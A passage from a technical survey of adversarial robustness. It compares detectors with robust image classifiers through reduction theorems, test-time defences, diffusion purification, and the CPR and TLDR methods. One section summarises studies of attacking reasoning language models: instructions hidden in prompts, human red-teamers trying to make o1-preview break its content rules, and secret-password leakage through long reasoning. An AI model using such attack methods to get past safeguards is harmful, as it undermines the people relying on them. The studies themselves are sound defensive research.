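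Theorem 4 still holds in this example. Its β covers every alteration that exists, including the forgeries, so it is at least as large as the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool h. But someone who measured β with real attacks would find almost no failures and wrongly expect a robust classifier at half the radius.

In principle, this gives the designers of the fourteen detectors another answer to Tramèr, which is that their claims could hold against every attack anyone can carry out, even if successful alterations exist. But nothing about the detectors makes this likely, since they use no secret keys and practical attacks defeated several of them. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect image classifiers. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) studies the more general case where both attackers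 and defenders have limited computing power.

With a detector of this kind, an efficient search is safer than an exhaustive one, because the attacker's change and the search together form a single efficient attack within ε. If the detector withstands all such attacks on an input, the search either returns the right label or finds nothing. The remaining difficulty is finding the original input.

*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) describes a task in which detection can be converted efficiently to classification. The natural inputs contain an encoded message and its signature. If an attacker damages the encoding, the learner decodes it into a short list of possible messages with their signatures. An efficient attacker cannot forge a signature, so only the original message in the list has a valid one, and the learner can recover the label instead of answering ⊥. The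 conversion is efficient because the task's designers chose a code that reduces the search to a few candidates. Nobody knows how to produce such a list for an altered photograph.

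## Whether more computation at test time makes classifiers more robust

Tramèr doubts the fourteen detectors because he assumes that a slow search at test time cannot by itself make a classifier much more robust. In 2022 he knew of no method that did this, and he pointed to growing evidence that robust classifiers need more data rather than more computation. The evidence most relevant to the forward construction is about inference, when a trained model labels a new picture.

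### Why data seemed to be the limit

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, provided the main theoretical support. In their task, an input of class +1 is a list of d numbers drawn around an unknown mean θ, and an input of class −1 is drawn around −θ. The noise in each number has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on natural inputs. To withstand an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius ε, however, a learner needs a number of examples n that grows almost with the square root of d:

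$$\frac{c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \leq\ n\ \leq\ c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Here c and c′ are constants, and the formula applies to radii between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The learner multiplies its one example by the label to get an estimate w of θ, and classifies a new input x by the sign of the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. For a natural input of class +1, this sum is 10,000 on average with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier errs less than once in 10,000 inputs. But w is mostly noise, and an attacker who may change every entry of x by 0.25 can exploit the noise in all 10,000 entries of w. This lowers the sum by about 10,200, so the classifier is wrong more often than right. If the learner averages four examples, the noise in w halves, the attacker can lower the sum by only about 5,400, and the error rate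 under attack falls below 0.1%. The number of examples needed grows with d.

The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm and every classifier, however slow. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues let the attacker work out the best estimate of θ from the training examples, then subtract it from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. This removes everything the learner could get from the examples about the difference between the classes, so the learner can only guess. The attack works as long as no entry of the estimate exceeds ε, but the estimate grows with more examples until the attacker can no longer cancel it. With fewer examples than that, even a slow search at inference cannot do better than guessing.

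Their experiments suggested that photographs might be similar. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network reached 100% robust accuracy on its training pictures but only 47% on test pictures. The network was thus large enough, and trained for long enough, to fit every training picture under attack, but it generalized poorly to new ones. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on natural pictures leveled off after far fewer training examples than robust accuracy did.

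This evidence is weaker for photographs than for the artificial task. A perfect score on the training set shows that working harder to fit the same pictures would not help, but computation has other uses. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second task in which every number in an input is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. A rounding step also reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

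The data need not be labelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust risk into ordinary error and instability, which is how often an alteration changes the prediction. Instability doesn't depend on the true label, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled pictures. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which additional training data makes robust models less accurate on natural inputs.

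### Nine defences that compute at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested Tramèr's assumption almost directly. It examined nine image classifiers that spend extra computation at inference, running an optimisation or another iterative procedure on each input to adjust either the image or the network before labelling it. All nine are designed to resist small alterations of images, which Theorem 4 covers.

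The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, except in the second row, where the radius is 2/255. The last column gives the same network's results without the additional step.

| What the defence does with each input | Running time | Reported robust accuracy | Measured by Croce and colleagues | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
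| Corrects the network's activations layer by layer | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Changes it to make all classes less likely | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Changes it to raise confidence in the first label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Changes it until two distorted copies get similar predictions | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Takes one step towards a goal learned in training | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
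| Changes it to look less suspicious to a detector | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores structure that distorted copies should share | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |

The five networks that were already robust gained nothing. The other four gained, but only the last defence gained much, and its 33.7% is far below what adversarial training achieves with a single run.

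Several of the original figures were too high because AutoAttack, a battery of attacks, returns the unaltered picture when it fails to fool a network. Some designers had run it on the network alone and then fed the results to the complete defence. Since the network was already robust, most of these pictures were unaltered. For the defence in the first row, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% with such pictures, and 52.2% after replacing them with the most damaging alterations they could find. The defence in the fourth row could never have helped, because raising a network's confidence in its own label doesn't change the label.

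The seventh defence, by Hwang and colleagues, resembles the forward construction. It searches around the input for a point that a detector, trained to tell adversarial pictures from natural ones, classifies as natural. An ordinary classifier then labels that point. Unlike the forward construction, it searches around every input, including those the detector would have accepted. The search lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points. As with PixelDefend, this doesn't show whether the search or the detector caused the drop.

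These results support Tramèr's assumption for methods that people can run. They are much weaker evidence about methods too slow to run, because even the slowest of the nine took only 518 times as long as the plain network, a tiny fraction of the time an exhaustive search would need. Croce and colleagues still consider adaptive test-time defences a promising direction.

### Removing the alteration with diffusion models

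Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model to clean a picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. DiffPure first adds noise to mask the attacker's alteration, and the diffusion model then removes the noise and what is left of the alteration. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too much noise erases what the picture shows, while too little leaves the alteration in place.

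DiffPure seemed to be the method Tramèr had not known of. It defended against small changes to images, did its computation at inference, and was too slow for real-time use. Its designers reported that it clearly outperformed earlier adversarial training and purification methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of face photographs. They also tested it against adaptive attacks, for which they calculated how each pixel affects the result through the whole purification process.

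The first tests had nevertheless been too weak. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), the usual attack frameworks failed against diffusion-based defences for technical reasons. Over many cleaning steps, the gradients that guide an attack shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Storing all the steps takes a lot of memory, and the noise changes the result from one run to the next. The new attack dealt with these problems and succeeded against the defences, so some of their apparent robustness had come from the difficulty of running an attack.

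Cleaning can add some robustness even when an attack on the defence succeeds. The last defence in the table, by Yoon and colleagues, is closely related to DiffPure. It lost more than half of its reported robust accuracy under a better attack, but the network it protects had no robust accuracy on its own.

Randomised smoothing, a related method, can provably make an ordinary network more robust by using more computation at inference. It labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues added a diffusion model that first removes the noise from each copy. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) mention randomised smoothing in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. But Tramèr's comparison is with the best adversarially trained classifiers, and none of the diffusion results described here shows a lasting advantage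 over them.

### More computation in training

More computation during training has clearly made classifiers more robust to small changes in images. Zaremba and colleagues describe how Wang and colleagues, in 2024, scaled up adversarial training to a network with about a billion parameters and about 5 billion training examples. On ImageNet, the network reached 83.9% accuracy on natural images and 71% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work.

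This is also almost nine points above the RobustBench record for the same radius, and it changes one of the comparisons with the fourteen detectors. Wang's network must have at least 71% at 1/255, where Ma and Liu's ImageNet result implies 68%. It can have at most 71% at 5/255, so it still falls short of the 76% that Hendrycks and Gimpel's result implies there. Neither comparison is quite fair, because Wang and colleagues used far more data than ImageNet contains. They increased data and computation together, so we can't tell from their result which of the two was lacking.

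Generated training images offer a better way to separate the effect of data from that of computation. Bartoldson's record-setting CIFAR-10 models were trained mostly on such images. A generator trained only on the original 50,000 photographs adds no information to them. Generated examples would therefore be useless in the artificial task of Schmidt and colleagues, whose limit applies to any method of learning from the original examples. If they help on CIFAR-10, the photographs contain information that ordinary adversarial training doesn't extract, and more computation can extract some of it. This weakens the claim that data is the limit, at least where the generator had no other source of data.

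In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) cite the study by their co-author Bartoldson as evidence that scaling up existing forms of adversarial training is highly inefficient. This was one of their reasons for turning to computation at inference.

Without adversarial training, making a model larger seems to help little. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Howe and colleagues that found larger language models tend to be slightly more robust, but not reliably. That result concerns prompts rather than images.

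### Reasoning models and attacks through prompts

The best-known claims that more computation at inference improves robustness concern reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Letting them write more increases the computation. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust, without adversarially training them for the tasks.

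In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker could write anything between the markers and tried to make the model give a particular answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the space with many worked examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length, the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer.

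Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels gave similar averages. More reasoning didn't help against automated attacks that reworded harmful requests until it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules.

These experiments do not test Theorem 4, which applies only when there is a natural input with a true label and a limit on how far the attacker may move it. Here the attacker can write anything between two markers, so there is no radius that the theorem could halve.

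In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the prompt experiments with twelve open-source models, cutting off or extending their reasoning to a set length. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of the instructions hidden in its input with 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, and about 75% with 16,000. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

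The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues counted what the models wrote in their reasoning. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, such as part of a secret password, the chance that at least one appears among L tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With p = 1/10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. For one model, the share of hidden instructions that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning is therefore a risk if attackers can read it. An image classifier that returns only a label doesn't have this problem.

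### Reasoning models and altered images

Zaremba and colleagues also ran one test of the kind that Theorem 4 covers. They used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered by up to 16/255 under the ℓ∞ distance to fool Google's chatbot Bard. A version of o1 that accepts images mislabelled 46% of them, and 39% with the most reasoning. The improvement is small, and the alterations targeted other models. An attack designed for o1 would probably have succeeded more often.

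McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning cannot help a model that misperceives the picture. When asked about an attacked photograph of a water bird, a model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and reasoning about that description could not have revealed the bird. They therefore compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The versions had received different amounts of adversarial training, and each chose among 30 labels for the Attack-Bard photographs, first directly and then after writing out its reasoning.

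| Adversarial training | Natural pictures, direct answer | Natural pictures, with reasoning | Attacked pictures, direct answer | Attacked pictures, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light, at 2/255 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive, at 8/255 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, reasoning produced a statistically significant improvement only in the two adversarially trained models. McDonald and colleagues conclude that computation at inference adds more robustness to models that already have some. But these two models gained about as much on natural pictures, so reasoning made them better at recognising pictures in general and did not reduce the damage done by the attack. The attack lowered the lightly trained model's accuracy by 5.5 points with or without reasoning, and did not lower the extensively trained model's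 accuracy in either case.

In another experiment, the attacker had full knowledge of the model and changed the picture step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for the shape of a football. The prompt included the sentence "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", which the model was supposed to trust over the picture if the two conflicted. McDonald and colleagues increased the computation by repeating this sentence. At a radius of 64/255, five repetitions raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 25 to 63 for the extensively trained model, but only from 6 to 7 for the model without adversarial training.

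This attack is much stronger than Attack-Bard, and the difference between the models is large, but the experiment provides little evidence about robust classifiers in Tramèr's sense. The prompt contained the correct answer, which an image classifier never receives. The number of steps measures the attacker's effort, while robust risk depends only on whether a successful alteration exists. At this very large radius, the attack also made the ball look more like a cube, so "cube" was no longer clearly a mistake.

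### How surprising a slow robust classifier would be

Modest gains in robustness from extra computation are no longer surprising. Extra computation during training has produced them on images, and randomised smoothing produces provable ones at inference. The detectors in Tramèr's comparison imply much larger gains. Lee's detector, for example, relies on an ordinary network and implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The closest measured case is Yoon's defence, which also adds computation at inference to a network that is not itself robust. It reached 33.7% at the smaller radius of 8/255.

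Searches that are too slow to run remain untested, and in theory the extra computation could either help or make no difference. In the random-code task, a classifier with unlimited time is almost perfect, while every efficient classifier can only guess if the cryptographic assumption holds. In Schmidt's task with too few examples, unlimited time does not help. Photographs may fall between these cases. Training on generated pictures has worked well, which makes it more plausible than in 2022 that a much more robust CIFAR-10 classifier could come from the same 50,000 photographs.

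But that success came from training, which can use all 50,000 photographs again, whereas the forward construction can only query a finished detector. A slow search can find the right label for an attacked picture only if the detector already accepts the right pictures and rejects the misleading ones around them. The fixed attacks used in most of the fourteen cases cannot show that it does.

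## Detectors built from robust classifiers, 2023–2024

Theorem 5 turns a robust classifier into a detector that rejects an input if the classifier's label changes anywhere nearby. This construction is closer to practice than the forward one, because adversarial training already produces fairly robust classifiers and only checking for a label change is too slow. In 2023 two overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replaced this check with a fast approximation and tested the detectors on images.

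### Two ways to approximate the check

One way to build a detector is to use a certified classifier and accept an input only if the certification method proves that all nearby inputs get the same label. This detector's only possible error is to reject an input unnecessarily. Tramèr points out that the idea is already implicit in Wong and Kolter's 2018 work on certified classifiers.

Unnecessary rejections lower the detector's accuracy on natural pictures, but it keeps the classifier's certified robust accuracy at twice the distance, because proofs of different labels for two pictures that close would contradict each other at the halfway point. Zhang's classifier has 39% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, so it yields a detector with at least 39% robust accuracy at 8/255 that needs only one attempted proof per picture. However, this detector labels only 39% of natural pictures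 correctly.

The alternative, which both groups chose, is to attack the classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD). This standard attack changes a picture in small steps that make its current label less likely, without leaving the given radius. If the label has changed by the end, the detector rejects the input. Every label change that PGD finds is real, so the detector never rejects an input that the exact construction would accept, and its accuracy on natural pictures is at least as high. But PGD can miss a label change and let an attack through, as the fast version of Counter-Attack can. The proof of Theorem 5 therefore no longer applies, and an attacker can look for altered pictures on which PGD fails.

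### A price for rejecting barely altered pictures

Chen and colleagues use CCAT, a detector that Stutz and colleagues published in 2020, to show the problem with letting detectors reject barely altered pictures without penalty. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, CCAT has 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and rejects fewer than 2% of natural pictures. But for 99.3% of the test pictures, it rejects at least one version altered by no more than 0.02.

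To take this into account, Chen and colleagues give each rejection a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the distance r between the altered picture and the original. Their step loss is 1 up to a chosen fraction *a* of the radius and 0 beyond it. Their ramp loss falls gradually:

$$\ell(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\Big)^{t}$$

With t = 2, the loss for rejecting a picture altered by half the radius is 1/4. The loss for a wrong label is always 1. The total robust loss is the average, over all natural pictures, of the highest loss an attacker can cause on each one.

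A designer may not know which rejection loss will suit a future application. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a whole curve s(a), which gives the robust risk when rejections count as errors up to the fraction *a* of the radius. For any smooth loss that falls from 1 to 0 over the radius, the curve determines the total robust loss L. For the ramp loss with t = 2, the formula is

$$L=\int_0^1 2\,(1-a)\,s(a)\,da$$

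Suppose a detector fails on 40% of pictures for every *a* below 1/2 and on 80% for every *a* above it. The lower half of the range carries three quarters of the weight, so the total loss is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Their own detector, CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection), adds the PGD check to an adversarially trained classifier. They set the radius of the check so that the detector rejects about 5% of correctly classified natural pictures on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 this radius is 0.0055, or 1.4/255, much less than the 4/255 used in Theorem 5 for attacks at 8/255. For two classes and an exact check, their theorem bounds the detector's robust risk at 8/255 by the classifier's robust risk at 6.6/255. The smaller radius keeps CPR accurate on natural pictures but gives up most of the possible gain in radius.

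Chen and colleagues designed adaptive attacks for this detector. CPR accepts a picture if the classifier gives the same label to the picture and to the point where PGD ends. One attack therefore looks for an altered picture that gets the same wrong label as its PGD endpoint. Other attacks look for slightly altered pictures that CPR rejects. The researchers ran all the attacks with various settings on 1,000 test pictures per data set, and counted a picture as a failure if any attack succeeded.

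The table gives total robust loss (lower is better) at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.3 on MNIST. The low-confidence detector and the version of CPR shown here both use classifiers trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, only natural rejections count | CIFAR-10, step loss up to 0.1ε | CIFAR-10, ramp loss, t = 2 | MNIST, only natural rejections count | MNIST, step loss up to 0.1ε | MNIST, ramp loss, t = 2 |
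|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection at low confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.168 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Sheikholeslami's detector | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.130 |

CPR has the lowest loss in every column except the last, where the loss penalizes it for rejecting larger alterations of digits that the classifier could have labelled correctly. The objection to free rejections matters a lot for CCAT but hardly at all for the others. Two other detectors in the study also changed very little under the step loss. On CIFAR-10 the step loss is less strict than it sounds, because 0.1ε is 0.8/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

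CPR's loss of 0.429 corresponds to 57.1% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. By Theorem 4, this implies that a classifier exists with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that Rebuffi's classifier reached at that perturbation size. CPR therefore passes the test that twelve of the fourteen audited detectors failed.

CPR's most striking result is on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, although its classifiers were trained only for 0.3. The version with ordinary adversarial training had a loss of 0.096, while every earlier detector except CCAT failed on all pictures. The theorem of Chen and colleagues explains this result. The PGD check has a radius of 0.1, so an attacker who can change a picture by 0.4 has to push it 0.1 past the classifier's border. That leaves 0.3 for reaching the border, which is the radius the classifiers were trained for. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the check reduces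 the attacker's reach by only 1.4/255, and CPR's loss was 0.781 at best.

### Detectors that learn from the test inputs

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combined the check with transductive learning, in which the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs during training. For example, a company could collect a day's uploads, train a model on them together with its labelled data, and then label the uploads. The attacker alters the uploads before the learner sees them.

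Goldwasser and colleagues combined transduction with rejection in 2020. Their guarantees cover attackers who may alter test inputs in any way. Their method, Rejectron, trains an additional network to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, and rejects those the network classifies as test inputs. In 2021 Montasser and colleagues studied transductive classifiers that cannot reject inputs, against attackers who can alter inputs only within a limited radius.

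Both results depend on the VC dimension V of the class of classifiers the learner chooses from. V is the largest number of inputs that these classifiers can label in every possible way. For classifiers that answer A below some threshold and B above it, V is 1, because none of them can label a smaller input B and a larger one A. A richer class has a higher V, and learning from it generally takes more examples.

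The table compares the known guarantees for two classes and n training examples, omitting constant factors and a smaller term. V′ is the VC dimension of a related class that also describes rejections.

| Learner | What must exist with zero robust risk | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | a classifier at ε | $2^{V}\log n/n$ |
| Ordinary detector | a detector at ε | $2^{V'}\log n/n$ |
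| Transductive classifier (Montasser) | a classifier at 2ε | $V\log n/n$ |
| Transductive detector (Goldwasser) | a classifier at ε | $\sqrt{V\log n/n}$ |
| Transductive detector (Palumbo) | a classifier at 2ε/3 | $V\log n/n$ |

Seeing the test inputs replaces 2^V with V in the bounds, which greatly reduces the number of examples they require. Because these are upper bounds, they don't prove that ordinary learners need exponentially many examples. Seeing the test inputs also doesn't improve the radius. By Theorem 5, an ordinary detector exists at ε if there is a classifier with zero robust risk at ε/2, which is a weaker condition than zero robust risk at 2ε/3.

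In Palumbo's setting, the learner fails on a test input if it gives a wrong label, or if it rejects an input that the attacker left unaltered. Suppose that some classifier in the class has zero robust risk at 2ε/3, and that there are n training and n test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every detector that the learner returns then fails on at most a share

$$\frac{V\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

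of the test inputs, whatever the attacker does within ε. With V = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this share is 1.5%. For neural networks, V is so large that the bound guarantees nothing at such sample sizes.

The proof uses a point q one third of the way from the natural picture x to the altered picture z. Since q is at most ε/3 from x, it can be treated as the output of a weaker attacker with radius ε/3. Montasser's theorem covers this attacker if a classifier with zero robust risk exists at twice that radius, hence the condition at 2ε/3. By the theorem, a classifier labels nearly all the points q correctly if it is right everywhere within ε/3 of the training pictures and its label is constant within ε/3 of every q. The detector rejects z if the classifier's label changes within ε/3 of z. If it accepts z, the label is constant in the regions around both q and z, and because these regions meet,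 z has the same label as q.

But the learner is given only z, not q, so it searches for a classifier whose label is constant within the full radius ε around z. Such a classifier is certain to exist only if some classifier has zero robust risk at 2ε, the condition Montasser and colleagues needed without rejection. Under the weaker condition at 2ε/3, the learner may find no suitable classifier, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

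*Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, the ICML 2024 version of the paper, gives an example in which the learner succeeds although no transductive classifier can. The natural inputs are −1 in one class and 1 in the other, the attacker can move each by a little less than 1.5, and the available classifiers change their label at a whole number. Only the classifier that changes at 0 fits the training data with enough room on both sides, so the learner finds it and rejects inputs within 1/2 of 0. Without a reject option, the learner would fail on half of the inputs, because the attacker could move them all to 0. But the ordinary reverse construction also solves this example, since the classifier that changes at 0 is robust to moves of 0.75. The example therefore shows the benefit of rejection more than the benefit of seeing the test inputs.

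The theory also covers the case where no classifier is perfect. The bound then includes twice the lowest robust risk that any classifier in the class achieves at radius 2ε/3, which is 5.3/255 for attacks at 8/255. Rebuffi's classifier has a robust risk of 21% at 4/255 and at least that at 5.3/255. If no classifier in the class did better, the theorem could guarantee at most 58% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited data.

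### The practical version and its results

Palumbo and colleagues derived a practical method from this theory, which they call TLDR (Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection). It trains a classifier h on the n labelled pictures (x, y) and the m unlabelled test pictures z by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal L(h(x),y)+\max_{x'}\mathcal L(h(x'),y)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{z}\max_{z'}\mathcal L(h(z'),h(z))$$

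Here 𝓛 is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the stated label, and x′ and z′ range over all pictures within ε of x and z. The first sum is adversarial training. The second sum uses the model's own label for each test picture and penalises changes to that label nearby. After training, the detector runs the PGD check on every test picture. The theory suggests a check radius of ε/3, but Palumbo and colleagues used ε/4, which is 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

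Testing such a defence is difficult because the learner produces the final model only after it receives the altered pictures. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined earlier transductive defences and introduced GMSA, an attack that uses stand-in models. In each round the attacker trains a stand-in on the current altered pictures, then alters the pictures again to fool all the stand-ins so far. For TLDR, Palumbo and colleagues added a term to the attack that pushes altered pictures away from the classifier's border, so that the PGD check accepts them. The attacker also leaves a picture unaltered if the stand-ins suggest that the learner will reject or mislabel it anyway.

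The table shows the results for small networks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. For defences with a reject option, the figures are robust accuracy with detection.

| Defence | Can reject | Uses test inputs | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no | no | 44.8% | 89.7% |
| Adversarial training with the PGD check | yes | no | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| TADV, an earlier transductive classifier | no | yes | 54.1% | 94.3% |
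| Rejectron | yes | yes | 14.5% | 72.1% |
| TLDR | yes | yes | 73.9% | 97.2% |

Despite its guarantees, Rejectron did not perform well with neural networks. On CIFAR-10, its best setting never rejected anything, and its other settings had a robust accuracy close to zero.

TLDR's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from the check. Robust accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 72.5% when Palumbo and colleagues left the test images out of training, but it fell to 51.6% when they removed the check instead. Learning from the test images may matter more in other settings, such as an ℓ2 radius of 128/255 on CIFAR-10, where TADV reached 81.3% without rejecting anything and TLDR reached 84.5%.

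The 72.5% is still about nine points higher than the 63.4% for adversarial training with the same check, although neither model learned from the test pictures. This is probably because the attacker had the finished model in the 63.4% experiment but only stand-ins in the 72.5% experiment, where the defender trains the final model afterwards with secret random choices. Plain adversarial training shows a similar difference, with 44.8% against direct attacks and 51.6% against attacks through stand-ins. Seven to nine points of TLDR's result may therefore come from denying the attacker access to the final model.

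The 63.4% figure is also uncertain. In another experiment, Palumbo and colleagues used the same attack objective against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with rejection and measured 45.8%. The two models may differ in training, but the gap makes it hard to tell how much the check adds on its own.

The 2024 version includes a more direct test of the reverse construction, without transduction. It compares a classifier at 4/255 with the detector that the PGD check makes from it at 8/255:

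| Network and data set | Classifier trained and attacked at 8/255 | Classifier trained and attacked at 4/255 | Detector attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The last two columns agree almost perfectly, as Theorem 5 predicts for an exact check. Part of this agreement is automatic if the PGD check covers the full 4/255. The detector then rejects the natural pictures on which PGD defeats the classifier at that radius, so its accuracy on natural pictures equals the classifier's measured robust accuracy. The attack also found hardly any further failures among the pictures that the detector labelled correctly, which was not guaranteed. An exact check would leave no such failures, so PGD seems to have missed few label changes that this attack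 could exploit.

Palumbo and colleagues tested their attack on modified models for which a successful alteration is guaranteed to exist. The attack found one in 93.5% to 95.3% of cases on MNIST and in more than 97% on CIFAR-10. Because some of the MNIST results fall below the usual pass mark of 95%, they concede that a slightly stronger attack may exist. They ran this test only on ordinary detectors, not on TLDR.

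*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* presents the check as a significant step towards the efficient reduction that Tramèr left as an open problem. This is true only for building a detector from a classifier. The check doesn't help with the opposite direction, which Tramèr used to question published detectors.

TLDR is also impractical for many uses. Training takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, and the owner must repeat it for every new batch of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues suggest using batches about as large as the training set, so that each round of training covers many inputs. Drones and self-driving cars could not use TLDR because they need immediate answers.

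### Which classifier to compare with

Palumbo and colleagues compared their 73.9% with 66.6%, the best result they cited for CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255. In the 2024 version they defend such comparisons by arguing that robust accuracy is always the share of inputs a defence handles correctly, even if "correctly" means something different in each setting. This reasoning makes sense for an operator who is content with rejections and wants to know how often each defence will fail.

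This comparison is less suitable for judging whether the method is a technical advance, because the reject option alone doubles the achievable radius. It is fairer to compare an ordinary detector at 8/255 with classifiers at 4/255, where Rebuffi's reached 79%. By this standard, 73.9% is a good result but not a breakthrough. Palumbo and colleagues note this themselves, and take their result being below 79% as evidence that their evaluation is reliable.

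The 2024 version reports 81.6% with a larger network, against 71.1% for the best classifier at 8/255. On CIFAR-100 it reports 57.9% against 42.7%. This version no longer mentions the comparison with 4/255. Its 81.6% is slightly above 79%, but classifiers have improved since Tramèr's audit. A rough estimate of robust accuracy at 4/255 for the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is 84%, the approximate midpoint between its accuracy on natural pictures and its robust accuracy at 8/255.

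Theorem 4 also doesn't directly apply to TLDR. The forward construction queries one fixed detector at many points around an altered picture, but a transductive learner's guarantee covers only the test inputs it receives, and other inputs would have produced a different model.

The argument can be adapted to search through whole test sets, but the result is weaker. Suppose a transductive detector fails on at most a share β of the test inputs under any attack within ε. After an attack within ε/2, we run the detector on every test set whose inputs are all within ε/2 of the altered ones, and keep the output with the fewest rejections. The original test set is one of the candidates, and the detector rejects at most a share β of it, so the output we keep also rejects at most a share β. By the triangle inequality, the test set that produced this output is within ε of the original, so at most a share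 β of its labels are wrong. If we replace the rejections with guesses, we get a transductive classifier that fails on at most a share 2β of the inputs under any attack within ε/2.

The 81.6% figure gives a β of 18.4%, so the implied transductive classifier has at least 63.2% robust accuracy at 4/255, which would not be surprising. This conclusion requires the 81.6% to hold against an attacker who knows the learner's random choices, because the search runs the learner. In TLDR's tests, the attacker did not know those choices.
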